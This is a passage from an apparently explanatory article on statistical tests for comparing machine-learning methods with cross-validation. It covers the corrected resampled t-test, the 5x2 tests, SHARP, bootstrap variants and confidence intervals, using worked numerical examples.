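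Only six of the 210 studies were exceptions, so these comparisons had little power and could have missed a modest benefit from strict journal policies. The neuroscience figure corresponds to 21 of 25 studies, so four of the six exceptions came from that field. It is clearer that no safeguard came close to solving the problem. Zeng and colleagues attribute it to a gap in knowledge rather than carelessness, because shared code and reporting checklists can't reveal a broken assumption that few researchers learn about. They add that they had made the same mistake in their own earlier papers.

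The 97% figure applies to studies that ran a test on cross-validation scores and described it clearly, about one in nine of the 1,875 studies that compared models. A larger group gave no clear test or interval, so a reader is more likely to find a bare difference between two scores than an invalid p-value. The review didn't measure how wrong the p-values were, which depends heavily on how many times each study repeated its cross-validation.

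The figure doesn't apply directly to machine-learning conferences either. According to Zeng and colleagues, researchers who develop algorithms mostly report average scores on several datasets and run no significance test. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, reports that only one of five papers he reviewed for a recent leading conference compared its models satisfactorily. Five papers are too few for an estimate, but his experience suggests that comparisons in this field are no better, even if the typical fault is different.

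### Invalid tests and false findings

Zeng and colleagues do not claim that 97% of the studies reached false conclusions. They recommend reassessing earlier findings rather than dismissing them, because the dependence between folds distorts the p-value but doesn't bias the average score. That score remains a valid estimate of performance on new data from the same source as long as no test information has leaked into training. A study's main conclusion may also rest on evidence other than a comparison between models.

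A large enough difference remains significant after correction. Suppose A's average advantage over B after ten runs had been 0.060 instead of 0.020, with the same standard deviation. The naive test would give t = 15. With a correlation of 0.13 between folds, the correct value would be about 3.8, and the p-value about 0.0003.

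## How does the corrected resampled t-test work, and when does it fail?

Researchers cannot estimate the correlation between folds from the fold scores of one dataset. In 1999, Nadeau and Bengio proposed calculating it from the sizes of the training and test sets instead. Their corrected resampled t-test uses the same fold differences as the naive paired t-test and changes only the standard error. It takes no extra computing time and removes most of the error, but it ignores nearly all the variation from the choice of training data.

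### Deriving the correction

Dividing the variance of the mean fold difference by the average value of S² gives the factor by which a test should multiply S²:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d)=E[S^2]\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)$$

The naive test uses 1/J alone.

Nadeau and Bengio worked with repeated random splits. For each split, the researcher draws n₂ of the n texts at random as a test set and trains both methods on the remaining n₁. To get a value for ρ, they assumed that A's advantage over B on a given text depends on that text and on the size of the training set, but not on which texts the training set contains. If the score is accuracy, each text then has a fixed value of 1 if only A classifies it correctly, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise.

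Let v be the variance of these values across texts. An average over n₂ texts has variance v/n₂. Two random splits draw their test sets independently, so the test sets share n₂²/n texts on average, which is ten texts when n₂ is 100 and n is 1,000. Each shared text adds v/n₂² to the covariance of the two averages, and together the shared texts add v/n. The correlation is therefore

$$\rho_0=\frac{v/n}{v/n_2}=\frac{n_2}{n_1+n_2}$$

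This is the share of the dataset that goes into each test set, or 0.1 for test sets of 100 texts out of 1,000. Since ρ₀/(1 − ρ₀) equals n₂/n₁, the corrected statistic is

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)S^2}}$$

The researcher compares the corrected t statistic with Student's t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom, as in the naive test. Nadeau and Bengio call ρ₀ a "naive surrogate" for the true correlation. They note that the variance estimate is too large when the true correlation is below ρ₀ and too small when it is above.

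As J grows, the 1/J term approaches zero and the variance estimate approaches S² × n₂/n₁. Under the assumption, this is v/n on average, the variance of a plain average over n separate texts. Running more splits therefore cannot give the result more certainty under this test than 1,000 texts can provide.

### The comparison of A and B

Bouckaert and Frank extended the correction to repeated K-fold cross-validation in 2004. The formula stays the same, with J equal to K × R for K folds and R repeats. Each test fold holds 1/K of the data, so n₂/n₁ is 1/(K − 1), which is 1/9 for ten folds and 1/4 for five.

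For A and B, n₂/n₁ is 100/900, or 0.111. The table repeats the earlier calculation with the corrected standard error and the same mean difference (0.020) and standard deviation (0.040).

| Runs of 10-fold cross-validation | Naive standard error | Corrected standard error | Corrected t | Corrected two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0126 | 0.0184 | 1.09 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.0089 | 0.0161 | 1.25 | 0.23 |
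| 5 | 0.0057 | 0.0145 | 1.38 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.0040 | 0.0139 | 1.44 | 0.15 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.0133 | 1.50 | 0.13 |

After ten runs, the naive p-value is a few in a million, while the corrected one is 0.15. More runs alone would not make the result significant, because the corrected p-value cannot fall below 0.13 unless the mean or the spread changes.

The correction has the same effect on real output from scikit-learn's comparison of two support vector machines. Ten folds again give n₂/n₁ = 1/9, so t falls from 2.611 to 0.75 and the one-sided p-value rises from 0.005 to about 0.23.

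### One run of K folds

The derivation applies to random splits, whose test sets overlap. In a single run of K-fold cross-validation the test folds don't overlap, so under the same assumption the fold averages are uncorrelated. The naive test would then be correct. With 10 folds, the corrected test would use a variance 2.11 times too large, giving it a false positive rate of about 1% instead of 5% and less power.

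For repeated runs, the assumption leads to a slightly different formula from the usual one. Every complete run tests all 1,000 texts once, so every run gives exactly the same average, and the variance of the mean stays at v/n however often the researcher repeats it. Working out the expected value of S² for K-fold runs then gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d)=E[S^2]\,\frac{1}{K-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{J}\right)$$

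Under the corrected test's own assumption, the variance multiplier for one run of ten folds should be 0.100, but the test uses 0.211. For ten runs the figures are 0.110 and 0.121, and with unlimited runs both are 0.111. The test is therefore consistent with its assumption when there are many runs. In a single run, the added 0.111 is a rough allowance for the effect of shared training data, which the assumption treats as zero.

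In the first row of the table, the p-value of 0.30 is larger than the naive 0.15 because the corrected test roughly doubles the variance, but the ten fold scores provide no evidence that doubling is the right amount. Some increase may well be needed, since naive tests on a single run produced too many false positives in simulations by both Dietterich and Zeng and colleagues. The fall from 0.30 to 0.15 over ten runs likewise comes entirely from the shrinking 1/J term, and is reasonable to the extent that repetition averages out the luck of a particular split.

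### What the assumption leaves out

The assumption's accuracy depends on how much a method's predictions change when its training set changes. A heavily regularised linear model with a few hundred coefficients may classify nearly every text the same way after training on a different 900 texts from the same source. Nearest-neighbour classifiers are less stable, because the prediction for a text can change whenever its closest training example moves into the test fold. Decision trees are also unstable, because a few different examples can change the first split and, with it, every branch below.

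Instability can make the corrected test overstate or understate the uncertainty. Some variation affects only one fold, such as that from an unlucky tree or poor random starting weights. This variation raises S² and lowers the correlation between folds. Repetition averages it away, but the corrected test still multiplies it by at least n₂/n₁ and so overstates the uncertainty.

Other variation comes from the dataset as a whole, for example when these 1,000 texts happen to be better training material for A than for B. This raises the correlation between folds but adds almost nothing to S², so the test understates the uncertainty.

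The test can detect very little of this dataset-wide variation. Under O'Connell and Speiser's approximation for scores such as accuracy, the naive variance estimate from a single run of ten-fold cross-validation includes all the test-case variance but only 1/81 of the training variance.

After many runs of ten-fold cross-validation, the corrected variance estimate converges on the naive estimate from a single run. Within one run, S² divides the sum of ten squared deviations by nine, but over many runs it effectively divides by ten for each run, so it is nine tenths as large on average. The correction then multiplies S² by about one ninth, the ratio of test to training data, which gives one tenth of the single-run S². This is the same factor, 1/J, that the naive test applies to a single run of ten folds.

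That is why the corrected p-value for A and B after ten runs, 0.15, is the same as the naive p-value after one. The correction removes the false certainty that repetition creates, but apart from its allowance for fold-specific noise, it accounts for variation in training data no better than a single naive test does. If the training variance were half the test-case variance and the two effects were unrelated, the corrected test would have a false positive rate of about 11% after many runs.

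The derivation also assumes that a fold's score is an average over its texts, but macro-F1 isn't an average of that kind. Each fold has only four texts from the rare class, so a single changed prediction can shift that class's F1 by a lot. The value of 0.1 is therefore a looser approximation for macro-F1 than for accuracy.

The next table shows how much a wrong value of ρ changes the false positive rate at the 5% level for 10-fold cross-validation. As before, the calculation assumes that fold differences are normally distributed and equally correlated.

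| True correlation ρ | Corrected test, one run | Corrected test, ten runs | Naive test, ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3% | 0.7% | 43% |
| 0.10 | 5% | 5% | 57% |
| 0.13 | 7% | 9% | 62% |
| 0.20 | 11% | 18% | 70% |
| 0.30 | 19% | 30% | 77% |

The corrected test is exact only at ρ = 0.1. Above that value it produces too many false positives, and more with ten runs than with one, because the allowance for shared training data shrinks. Even at ρ = 0.3, it produces less than half as many false positives as the naive test.

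### Results in simulations

Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction by comparing a classification tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier, two algorithms that fit the correction's assumption badly. They drew 500 datasets of 300 examples each from a collection of 20,000 printed letters. As Dietterich had done, they distorted the nearest-neighbour classifier's similarity measure until the classifier was no better than the tree. They then counted how often each of five tests gave a significant result at the 10% level.

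A t-test on a single train-test split rejected the null hypothesis too often, and so did the naive t-test on repeated splits, whose false positive rate they called "ridiculously high". The corrected t-test's rate stayed close to the 10% level, and was either not significantly above it or only just so. With 500 datasets, a rate had to exceed roughly 12% to count as significantly too high, so the experiment could have missed a small excess.

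Comparing the power of the tests was harder because they estimate performance at different training sizes. Dietterich's 5×2 test, which uses five runs of two-fold cross-validation, trains on half the data. To match that training size in the other tests, Nadeau and Bengio trained on 150 examples, tested on 30 and left the other 120 unused. The corrected test still had more power than the 5×2 test, which bases its estimate of the difference on a single fold. In their normal setting, with nine tenths of the data used for training, the corrected test's false positive rate was at or slightly below its target. Using more than 15 splits added little power.

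Zeng and colleagues got less favourable results for the corrected test in 2026, using 420 scenarios instead of one pair of algorithms. They ran it on 300 fold differences, from either 60 runs of 5-fold or 30 runs of 10-fold cross-validation. Its false positive rate was significantly above 5% in 19% of the scenarios with five folds and in 44% with ten. A test with a true rate of exactly 5% would show such an excess by chance in about 3% of scenarios, while the naive test showed it in all of them.

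Much of this is probably because they gave each model its own wrong labels. All the folds share this variation in the training data, so the corrected test largely misses it. The variation is absent when both methods learn from the same labels. When Zeng and colleagues repeated the analysis under a different simulation scheme, the corrected test's false positive rate was 5%.

Five folds probably have an advantage because the test multiplies S² by 1/4 with five folds but only 1/9 with ten. Variation specific to a single fold raises S², but averaging 300 fold differences removes almost all of it from the mean. The test therefore overestimates this part of the variance. The surplus, which is larger with five folds, can offset some of the training variance that the test misses.

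In the same study, the corrected test was among the most powerful of the tests that account for dependence. Only SHARP, Zeng and colleagues' own test, which runs cross-validation separately on two halves of the dataset, had more power. Under the alternative scheme, the two had similar power. With five folds, the corrected test's 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference 95% of the time on average, but this share varied widely between scenarios. Zeng and colleagues attribute the variation to the test's fixed correlation, which is too high for some algorithms and datasets and too low for others.

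They recommend SHARP as the default for a single dataset and the corrected test as a reasonable alternative, especially for small samples, where halving the data could change which method does better. This is a strong reason to prefer the corrected test for 1,000 texts with only 40 in the rarest class.

### Averaging each run before the correction

Some researchers average the differences from the ten folds of each run before they apply the corrected test, so ten runs give ten values instead of 100. This produces far too many false positives, even though the smaller J makes it look cautious.

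Each run's average covers all 1,000 texts, so the averages differ only because each run splits the texts into folds differently. If every text had a fixed value, as the correction assumes, all ten averages would be identical, so their variance would be zero and t would be infinite, even if A's advantage existed only in these texts. The formula uses a correlation of 0.1, although the correlation between run averages is close to 1.

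Suppose the ten run-averaged differences between A and B have a mean of 0.020 and a standard deviation of 0.005. With J = 10, the formula gives a standard error of 0.005 × √(1/10 + 1/9), or 0.0023. Then t is 8.7 and the p-value is about 0.00001. The same test on the 100 fold differences gives a p-value of 0.15.

Zeng and colleagues found published studies that made this mistake, and in their simulations it gave a high false positive rate. The phrase "corrected resampled t-test, ten repeats of 10-fold cross-validation" could describe either calculation. The correct number of values to enter is K × R.

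### Software and a published example

The correction is simple enough to add to any script, and some packages include it. Weka, a machine-learning toolkit written in Java, has a *PairedCorrectedTTester* class that works like its ordinary paired t-test but uses the corrected statistic. The user specifies which columns of a results file hold the run and fold numbers, and the class compares the methods at the 5% level by default.

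The R package correctR has separate functions for repeated random splits, a single K-fold run and repeated K-fold cross-validation. The function for a single run uses ρ = 1/K, which gives the same correction as the test-to-training ratio, 1/(K − 1). In the package's formulas, n is the number of fold scores, but the documentation's example for a single run enters n = 100 with only 30 pairs of scores. This gives t = 6.05, whereas n = 30 would give about 4.9.

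Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, used the corrected test to examine whether a model using 50 genetic probes could identify Parkinson's disease patients as well as one using 1,000. They analysed blood samples from 40 patients and 19 healthy people, each with measurements from 22,277 probes. Both models were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and the researchers chose the probes within each training set.

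One study compared two panels using stratified 5-fold cross-validation repeated three times, which gave 15 differences, one per fold. The larger panel had an area under the ROC curve of 0.844, and the smaller one 0.811. For the difference of 0.033, the corrected test gave a 95% confidence interval from −0.065 to 0.130 and p = 0.486.

With 15 differences and five folds, the corrected standard error is √(1 + 15/4), or about 2.2, times the naive one. The naive interval would have run from about −0.01 to 0.08, with a p-value of about 0.14. The difference is not significant under either test, but the tests support different conclusions about how much the smaller panel might lose. Datta and Miranda Soberanis had set margins of 0.05 and 0.10 for an acceptable loss. The corrected one-sided 95% limit on the loss was 0.113, so they couldn't show that the smaller panel was within either margin. The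 naive limit would have been about 0.07, and they could have reported that 50 probes were as good as 1,000 to within 0.10.

A much larger difference in the same data remained significant after the correction. A different kind of model, a penalised logistic regression, scored 0.998 when its 50 probes were chosen using every participant's diagnosis, including those in the test folds, and 0.711 when they were chosen within each training set. The corrected interval for the difference ran from 0.096 to 0.477, with a one-sided p-value of 0.003.

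## Which other tests compare two methods on one dataset?

The corrected resampled t-test sets the correlation between folds from the sizes of the training and test sets, regardless of which methods are compared. Researchers who don't want to rely on that value can use other tests. Some split the data so that less of it overlaps, and one, SHARP, estimates the correlation. Others use the usual fold differences but require stronger evidence for significance, though some popular ones don't require enough.

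### McNemar's test on a held-out set

For McNemar's test, a researcher splits the data once, trains each method once on the larger part, and runs both trained models on the rest. Suppose the researcher holds out 200 of the 1,000 texts, trains A and B on the other 800, and gets these counts:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 140 | 22 |
| A wrong | 14 | 24 |

A is right on 81% of the texts and B on 77%. McNemar's test uses only the 36 texts on which exactly one model is right. A fails on 14 of them and B on 22. If the models were equally accurate on texts of this kind, the 36 would tend to split evenly. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ for the two counts, the test statistic is

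$$\chi^2=\frac{(|n_A-n_B|-1)^2}{n_A+n_B}=\frac{(8-1)^2}{36}=1.36$$

The numerator subtracts 1 because counts are whole numbers while the chi-squared distribution is continuous. If the two models are equally accurate, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. A value of 1.36 gives p = 0.24. With 36 disagreements, a split of at least 25 to 11 would be needed for significance. When disagreements are few, an exact binomial test is safer than this approximation.

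The test is valid because the training set is fixed and each test text counts once, so the results on different texts are independent. However, Dietterich points out that a single training set can't show how much the result depends on the choice of training data or on randomness inside the algorithms. The test therefore compares the learning algorithms only if those sources of variation are small. It also compares them at 800 training texts instead of 1,000.

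A ranking on 200 texts is easily reversed, so Zeng and colleagues don't recommend a single split for small datasets. McNemar's test also compares accuracy. Only about eight of the 200 test texts come from the rare class, so a large gain in macro-F1 from that class would hardly change the test's contingency table.

Pooling the predictions from all ten folds would fill the table with 1,000 test texts instead of 200, but it would bring back the dependence that makes other tests on individual cross-validated examples unreliable.

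### The 5×2 tests

Dietterich proposed the 5×2 t-test, which uses five runs of two-fold cross-validation. In each run, the researcher randomly splits the 1,000 texts into two halves, trains both methods on one half and tests them on the other, then swaps the halves. The two training sets in a run share no texts, but each half is still training data for one fold difference and test data for the other.

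Write $d_{r1}$ and $d_{r2}$ for the two fold differences in run r. Each run gives its own estimate of the variance, and the test averages the five:

$$s_r^2=\frac{(d_{r1}-d_{r2})^2}{2},\qquad t=\frac{d_{11}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{r=1}^{5}s_r^2}}$$

The researcher compares t with Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. The test produces few false positives because its numerator is a single fold difference, the first one in the first run. That difference has variance σ². If the two differences in a run have correlation ρ, $s_r^2$ averages σ²(1 − ρ), so it understates the variance of the numerator by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ). For ρ = 0.1 this factor is 1.11, while the naive paired t-test on ten folds understates the variance of its mean by a factor of 2.11. More runs wouldn't increase the understatement, because the numerator is not an average whose estimated variance shrinks as runs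 are added.

Suppose A and B give the following differences in macro-F1:

| Run | Tested on one half | Tested on the other half | $s_r^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.012 | 0.000181 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.027 | 0.000181 |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.000098 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.000162 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.028 | 0.000338 |

The square root of the average variance is 0.0138, so t = 0.031/0.0138 = 2.24 and p is about 0.08. A is ahead on all ten folds, by an average of 0.019, but the p-value depends mostly on which fold the script happened to run first. If the fold with a difference of 0.002 had come first, p would have been 0.89, and if the one with 0.033 had, p would have been 0.06.

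In 1999, Ethem Alpaydin proposed a 5×2 F-test that uses all ten differences in the numerator:

$$F=\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{5}\left(d_{r1}^2+d_{r2}^2\right)}{2\sum_{r=1}^{5}s_r^2}$$

The researcher compares F with an F distribution with 10 and 5 degrees of freedom, for which the 5% threshold is 4.74. The ten differences above give F = 2.44 and p = 0.17, whatever their order.

The F distribution is only an approximation here, because it requires an independent numerator and denominator. If $m_r$ is the average of the two differences in run r, the statistic is algebraically equal to

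$$F=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\sum m_r^2}{\sum s_r^2}$$

and so can never fall below one half. The five averages all come from the same 1,000 texts and are usually close to one another. If they were identical, and the two halves of each run uncorrelated, the F-test would amount to a t-test on their common value with a threshold of 2.91 instead of 2.57. Its false positive rate would be about 3%, which leaves some room for a modest correlation between the halves.

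Both 5×2 tests need only ten training runs per method, but each model trains on 500 texts. Dietterich recommended the t-test for algorithms that researchers can run ten times, because it had slightly more power than McNemar's test and directly measured the variation due to training data. He recommended McNemar's test for algorithms that they can run only once.

### Calibrated degrees of freedom

In 2003, Remco Bouckaert suggested adjusting a test's degrees of freedom. He argued that reusing the same data leaves fewer effective degrees of freedom than the number of fold differences implies. The researcher can estimate the effective number by generating many datasets on which two algorithms are equally good, then adjusting the degrees of freedom until the test finds a significant difference 5% of the time. For ten runs of 10-fold cross-validation, Bouckaert arrived at 10 degrees of freedom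 instead of 99.

The calibrated number f also replaces the number of folds in the standard error:

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{S/\sqrt{f+1}}$$

For A and B this gives a standard error of 0.040/√11, or 0.0121. Then t = 1.66 with 10 degrees of freedom, and p = 0.13, close to the 0.15 from the corrected t-test. Changing only the degrees of freedom would have made little difference, because the naive t of 5.00 is highly significant even with 10.

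If the fold differences are normal and equally correlated with ρ = 0.1, the calibrated test has a false positive rate of about 6%. It therefore gives nearly the same result as the corrected t-test and has the same weakness. Its 10 degrees of freedom suit algorithms and datasets like those used in the calibration, and the fold scores don't show whether A and B are like them.

### Wilcoxon and sign-flip tests

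Both of these tests drop the t-test's assumption of normality but keep its assumption of independence, so on folds they are about as overconfident.

The sign-flip test compares the observed mean with the means it gets from random sign reversals, whose standard deviation is

$$\frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{J} d_j^2}$$

Under the null hypothesis, the mean of the 100 fold differences between A and B has a standard deviation of 0.0045, only slightly more than the naive standard error of 0.0040. The observed mean of 0.020 is 4.5 standard deviations from zero, so p is about 0.000007. If the differences are roughly normal, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives almost the same p-value.

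A permutation test that flips the sign of each fold difference independently assumes that each difference could have come out the other way without affecting the rest. This assumption fails because all 100 differences share an error from the dataset. To account for that shared error, the test would have to flip all the signs together. That leaves only two arrangements, with mean differences equally far from zero, so the two-sided p-value would always be 1.

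### The empirical test of differences and the bootstrap

The empirical test of differences uses the J fold differences as a distribution instead of computing a standard error from them. The researcher counts the differences with the less common sign, divides by J and doubles the result to get a p-value. Zeng and colleagues trace the test to a few brain-imaging studies, which called it the exact test of differences.

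If the 100 differences between A and B follow a normal distribution, about 31 of them are negative, and p = 0.62. With a standard deviation of 0.040, the mean difference would have to reach 0.078 for B to score higher on fewer than 2.5% of the folds. The corrected t-test is significant once the mean difference reaches about 0.028.

The test is cautious because it compares the mean with the spread of individual folds. After many runs, the mean has a standard deviation of about σ√ρ over redraws of the dataset, while the folds of one dataset have a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ). The two are equal when ρ = 0.5, and the test then has the right false positive rate. For any smaller ρ, the folds vary more than the mean does and the test is conservative. For ρ = 0.1, the mean would have to be almost six of its own standard deviations from zero to be significant, so the test would almost never give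 a false positive but would also miss most real differences. Running more folds would not help, because the share of folds with the less common sign settles to a constant.

"Bootstrap" is the name for several procedures that draw repeated samples with replacement, and their results differ completely. Zeng and colleagues tried three:

- *Bootstrapping the training set.* The researcher draws 1,000 texts with replacement to form a training set, which on average contains about 630 different texts. Both methods train on it, and the texts that were not drawn form the test set. After 300 rounds, the researcher declares a difference if the middle 95% of the 300 results excludes zero.
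- *Bootstrapping the fold differences and applying the empirical test.* The researcher runs ordinary cross-validation, draws 1,000 values with replacement from the fold differences, and counts signs.
- *Bootstrapping the fold differences and applying the naive t-test.* The researcher draws the same 1,000 values but treats them as 1,000 observations.

In the simulations, the first two procedures kept false positives at or below 5% but had low power. Both use the spread of single results, as the empirical test does. Bootstrapping the training set is the less extreme of the two because its test sets contain about 37% of the data. Under the assumption behind the corrected t-test, the correlation is therefore 0.37, much closer to 0.5 than the 0.1 of ten-fold cross-validation, and the false positive rate would be about 1%.

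The naive t-test on bootstrapped values produced far too many false positives. The 1,000 values are copies of the original fold differences, so the sample size is an arbitrary number chosen by the researcher. For a single run of ten folds with a mean difference of 0.020 and a standard deviation of 0.040, the test would give a t of around 16.

A milder version of the same mistake is to bootstrap the J fold differences and use the standard deviation of the resampled means as the standard error. This gives approximately S/√J, which is the naive standard error.

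### SHARP

Zeng and colleagues designed SHARP (Split-HAlf RePeated) to estimate the correlation between results instead of assuming it. Ordinary cross-validation can't separate this correlation from the variance because every pair of folds shares data, so SHARP adds pairs of results that share none.

1. The researcher cuts the 1,000 texts at random into two halves of 500.
2. Within each half, the researcher runs K-fold cross-validation of both methods and averages the fold differences. This gives two numbers, $h_{r1}$ and $h_{r2}$, one per half.
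3. The researcher repeats both steps R times, with new halves each time.

The halves in one repetition have no texts in common, so $h_{r1}$ and $h_{r2}$ are independent. Results from different repetitions are correlated, because their halves overlap. Let σ² now be the variance of one half's result and ρ the correlation between any two results from different repetitions. The grand mean $\bar h$ of all 2R results then has variance

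$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar h)=\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{2R}+\frac{R-1}{R}\,\rho\right)$$

The factor (R − 1)/R is there because each result is uncorrelated with its partner and correlated with the other 2R − 2.

Both σ² and ρ can be estimated from the data. The difference between the two halves of one repetition has variance 2σ², so half its square estimates σ² without involving ρ. The difference between results from separate repetitions has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), and comparing the two variances gives ρ. The texts in one half may happen to be better training material for A than for B. In ordinary cross-validation, this chance advantage affects every fold and looks real. Here the other half doesn't share it, so it widens the gap between $h_{r1}$ and $h_{r2}$ and raises the estimate of σ².

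Zeng and colleagues use a score test to get a p-value from this. They assume that the results follow a normal distribution and find the values of σ² and ρ that fit best if the true difference is zero. They put these values into the variance formula, divide $\bar h$ by the square root of the result, and compare the ratio with a standard normal distribution. In their simulations, the score test controlled false positives better than a likelihood ratio test and several tests that estimated the variance without setting the true difference to zero.

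If the choice of training texts makes no difference for A and B, and macro-F1 behaves like an average over texts, the standard deviation of 0.040 on folds of 100 texts would fall to about 0.018 on halves of 500. Halves from different repetitions share 250 texts on average, so ρ would be 0.5. The standard error would be 0.0126, and a mean of 0.020 would give z = 1.58 and p = 0.11. If variation from the choice of training texts instead raises σ to 0.024 and ρ stays the same, the standard error rises to 0.017, z falls to 1.18 and p rises to 0.24. The corrected t-test is barely sensitive to this variation, so it would give nearly the same p-value in both cases.

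Repetition can't create false certainty here, because the variance of the grand mean is σ²/2 for one repetition and approaches ρσ² as the number of repetitions R grows. When ρ is 0.5, these two values are equal and further repetitions don't change the variance.

Nadeau and Bengio had used split halves for the same purpose in 1999, alongside their corrected t-test. They also ran the comparison separately in two random halves, estimated the variance as half the squared difference between the two results, and averaged this estimate over many splits. But they used it to judge the mean from the full dataset, and it is too large for that because a result from half the data varies more than one from all of it. If the results were plain averages over texts, their estimate would be double the correct value, and a test at the 5% level would have a false positive rate of about 0.6%.

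SHARP removes that surplus by also taking the mean from the halves and by estimating ρ. But unlike Nadeau and Bengio's version, it doesn't test the comparison at full training size.

### Power, and the price of splitting

To measure power, Zeng and colleagues repeated their false positive simulations but shuffled labels in only one of the two copies of each dataset, so the algorithm trained on the clean copy was better by construction. They counted how often each test gave a significant difference in favour of the clean copy, and averaged over the same 420 scenarios.

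With five folds in each half and 60 repetitions, SHARP had more power than any other test that controlled its false positive rate. Its power was 27.8 percentage points higher than the 5×2 t-test's on average, but only slightly higher than the corrected t-test's, or no higher at all. The 5×2 F-test had more power than the 5×2 t-test but less than SHARP. The empirical test of differences had less power than SHARP, the corrected t-test or the 5×2 t-test.

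SHARP also kept its false positive rate at about 5% in nearly all scenarios, under both schemes. Its advantage over the corrected t-test is therefore somewhat larger than the power figures suggest, because the corrected test sometimes detected more differences only by rejecting too often.

SHARP's main drawback is that it trains on less data, and the method that does better at the smaller size may do worse on the full dataset. The simulations could not show this because they compared an algorithm trained on clean labels with the same algorithm trained on corrupted ones, and the clean-label version wins at almost any sample size. With two different methods, the winner can depend on the size. A simple linear classifier may beat a large neural network on 400 texts and lose to it on 900. SHARP with five folds trains on 400 of the 1,000 texts, so a significant result in favour of the linear classifier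 would be correct for that size but misleading for the full dataset.

Rare classes make this worse. Each half holds 20 of the 40 rare texts, so five-fold cross-validation within a half trains on 16 and tests on four per fold, while 10-fold cross-validation on the full dataset trains on 36. With ten folds per half, each test fold would contain only two. Zeng and colleagues left out their smallest digit samples, 100 images in ten classes, because they couldn't guarantee an image of every class in each test fold.

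SHARP trains each method 600 times (60 repetitions of five folds in each of two halves), which is quick for a linear model but impractical for a large network. Zeng and colleagues provide code that works with scikit-learn. The test suits a dataset of several thousand balanced examples better than these 1,000 texts.

The table lists the tests and the number of training runs each requires per method. For tests that allow any number of repetitions, the count is from Zeng and colleagues' simulations, except that the calibrated test's count is for ten runs of ten-fold cross-validation.

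| Test | What it assumes | False positives | Power | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test | The choice of training set matters little | Low | Slightly below the 5×2 t-test | 1 |
| Naive t-test, Wilcoxon or sign-flip test on folds | Folds are independent | Far too many, and more with repetition | Not meaningful | 10 to 300 |
| Corrected resampled t-test | ρ equals the test share of the data | Near 5%, sometimes above | Second to SHARP, or equal | 300 |
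| Calibrated t-test | Degrees of freedom carry over from simulated data | Not included in the 2026 simulations | Not included in the 2026 simulations | 100 |
| 5×2 t-test | Halves are nearly independent; ranking is the same at half the data | Controlled | 27.8 points below SHARP | 10 |
| 5×2 F-test | Same as the 5×2 t-test | Controlled | Between the 5×2 t-test and SHARP | 10 |
| Empirical test of differences | ρ is at most 0.5 | Controlled, often far below 5% | Very low | 300 |
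| Bootstrapped training sets, middle 95% of results | Correlation between rounds is at most 0.5 | Controlled | Well below SHARP | 300 |
| Naive t-test on bootstrapped fold differences | Copies of fold differences are new observations | Far too many | Not meaningful | 300 |
| SHARP | Normal results with one common correlation; ranking is the same at half the data | Controlled | Highest | 600 |

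## Can a confidence interval around a cross-validated score be trusted?

A confidence interval gives a range for the true value of a score or a difference. Its coverage is the share of datasets, over many redraws from the same source, for which the range contains that value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. Intervals from cross-validation need an estimate of the same variance as the significance tests, so they can fail for the same reason. The true value they should contain also depends on whether the cross-validated score is meant to describe the ten models trained on the folds, the final model, or the learning algorithm.

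### Intervals from single examples

One run of K-fold cross-validation gives each text i one loss $e_i$, which for accuracy is 1 if the model misclassifies the text and 0 if not. The usual interval treats the n losses as independent observations:

$$\bar e\pm 1.96\,\frac{s_e}{\sqrt n}$$

Here $\bar e$ is the average loss and $s_e$ is the standard deviation of the losses. If method A misclassifies 190 of the 1,000 texts, $s_e$ is 0.392 and the standard error is 0.0124, so the interval for A's error rate runs from 16.6% to 21.4%.

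When comparing models A and B, each text's value is B's loss minus A's. Suppose B misclassifies 230 texts, including 110 that A gets right, while A misclassifies 70 that B gets right. The average difference is 4 percentage points, and the interval runs from 1.4 to 6.6 points. This method doesn't work for macro-F1.

Zeng and colleagues found that significance tests on single examples gave too many false positives. Even so, theorems justify the interval above for large datasets if the learning algorithm is stable and the interval is meant to cover only a particular target.

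### Central limit theorems and stability

The classical central limit theorem makes the average of many independent values approximately normal. Cross-validation losses are not independent, but Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020) proved a version of the theorem for them in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*. Their target is the average true error of the K trained models. They showed that if the algorithm is stable enough, the gap between the cross-validated error and this target behaves like an average over n independent texts, each with a fixed difficulty.

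An algorithm is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes its results. To measure this, Bayle and colleagues take a training set D and a copy D′ with one example replaced. Let h′ be a model's loss on a new example, minus that model's average loss over all new examples. Their measure is the average squared change:

$$s=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(h'(Z_0,D)-h'(Z_0,D')\right)^2\right]$$

Subtracting the model's average loss cancels out a change that makes the model slightly worse on every text. Such a change is harmless because it moves the estimate and the target together.

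The theorem requires $ns/\sigma_V^2$ to approach zero as the dataset grows, where $\sigma_V^2$ is the variance of the expected loss from one text to another. The factor n matters because each text influences nearly all the models, and many small influences add up. Bayle and colleagues also bound the variance that the independent approximation leaves out by $\tfrac32 n(1-\tfrac1K)s$, or 1,350s for 1,000 texts in ten folds. If $\sigma_V^2$ is about 0.15, this bound is less than a tenth of $\sigma_V^2$ only when s is below about 0.00001. For accuracy, s is that small if replacing one training text changes the result for no more than one new text in 90,000.

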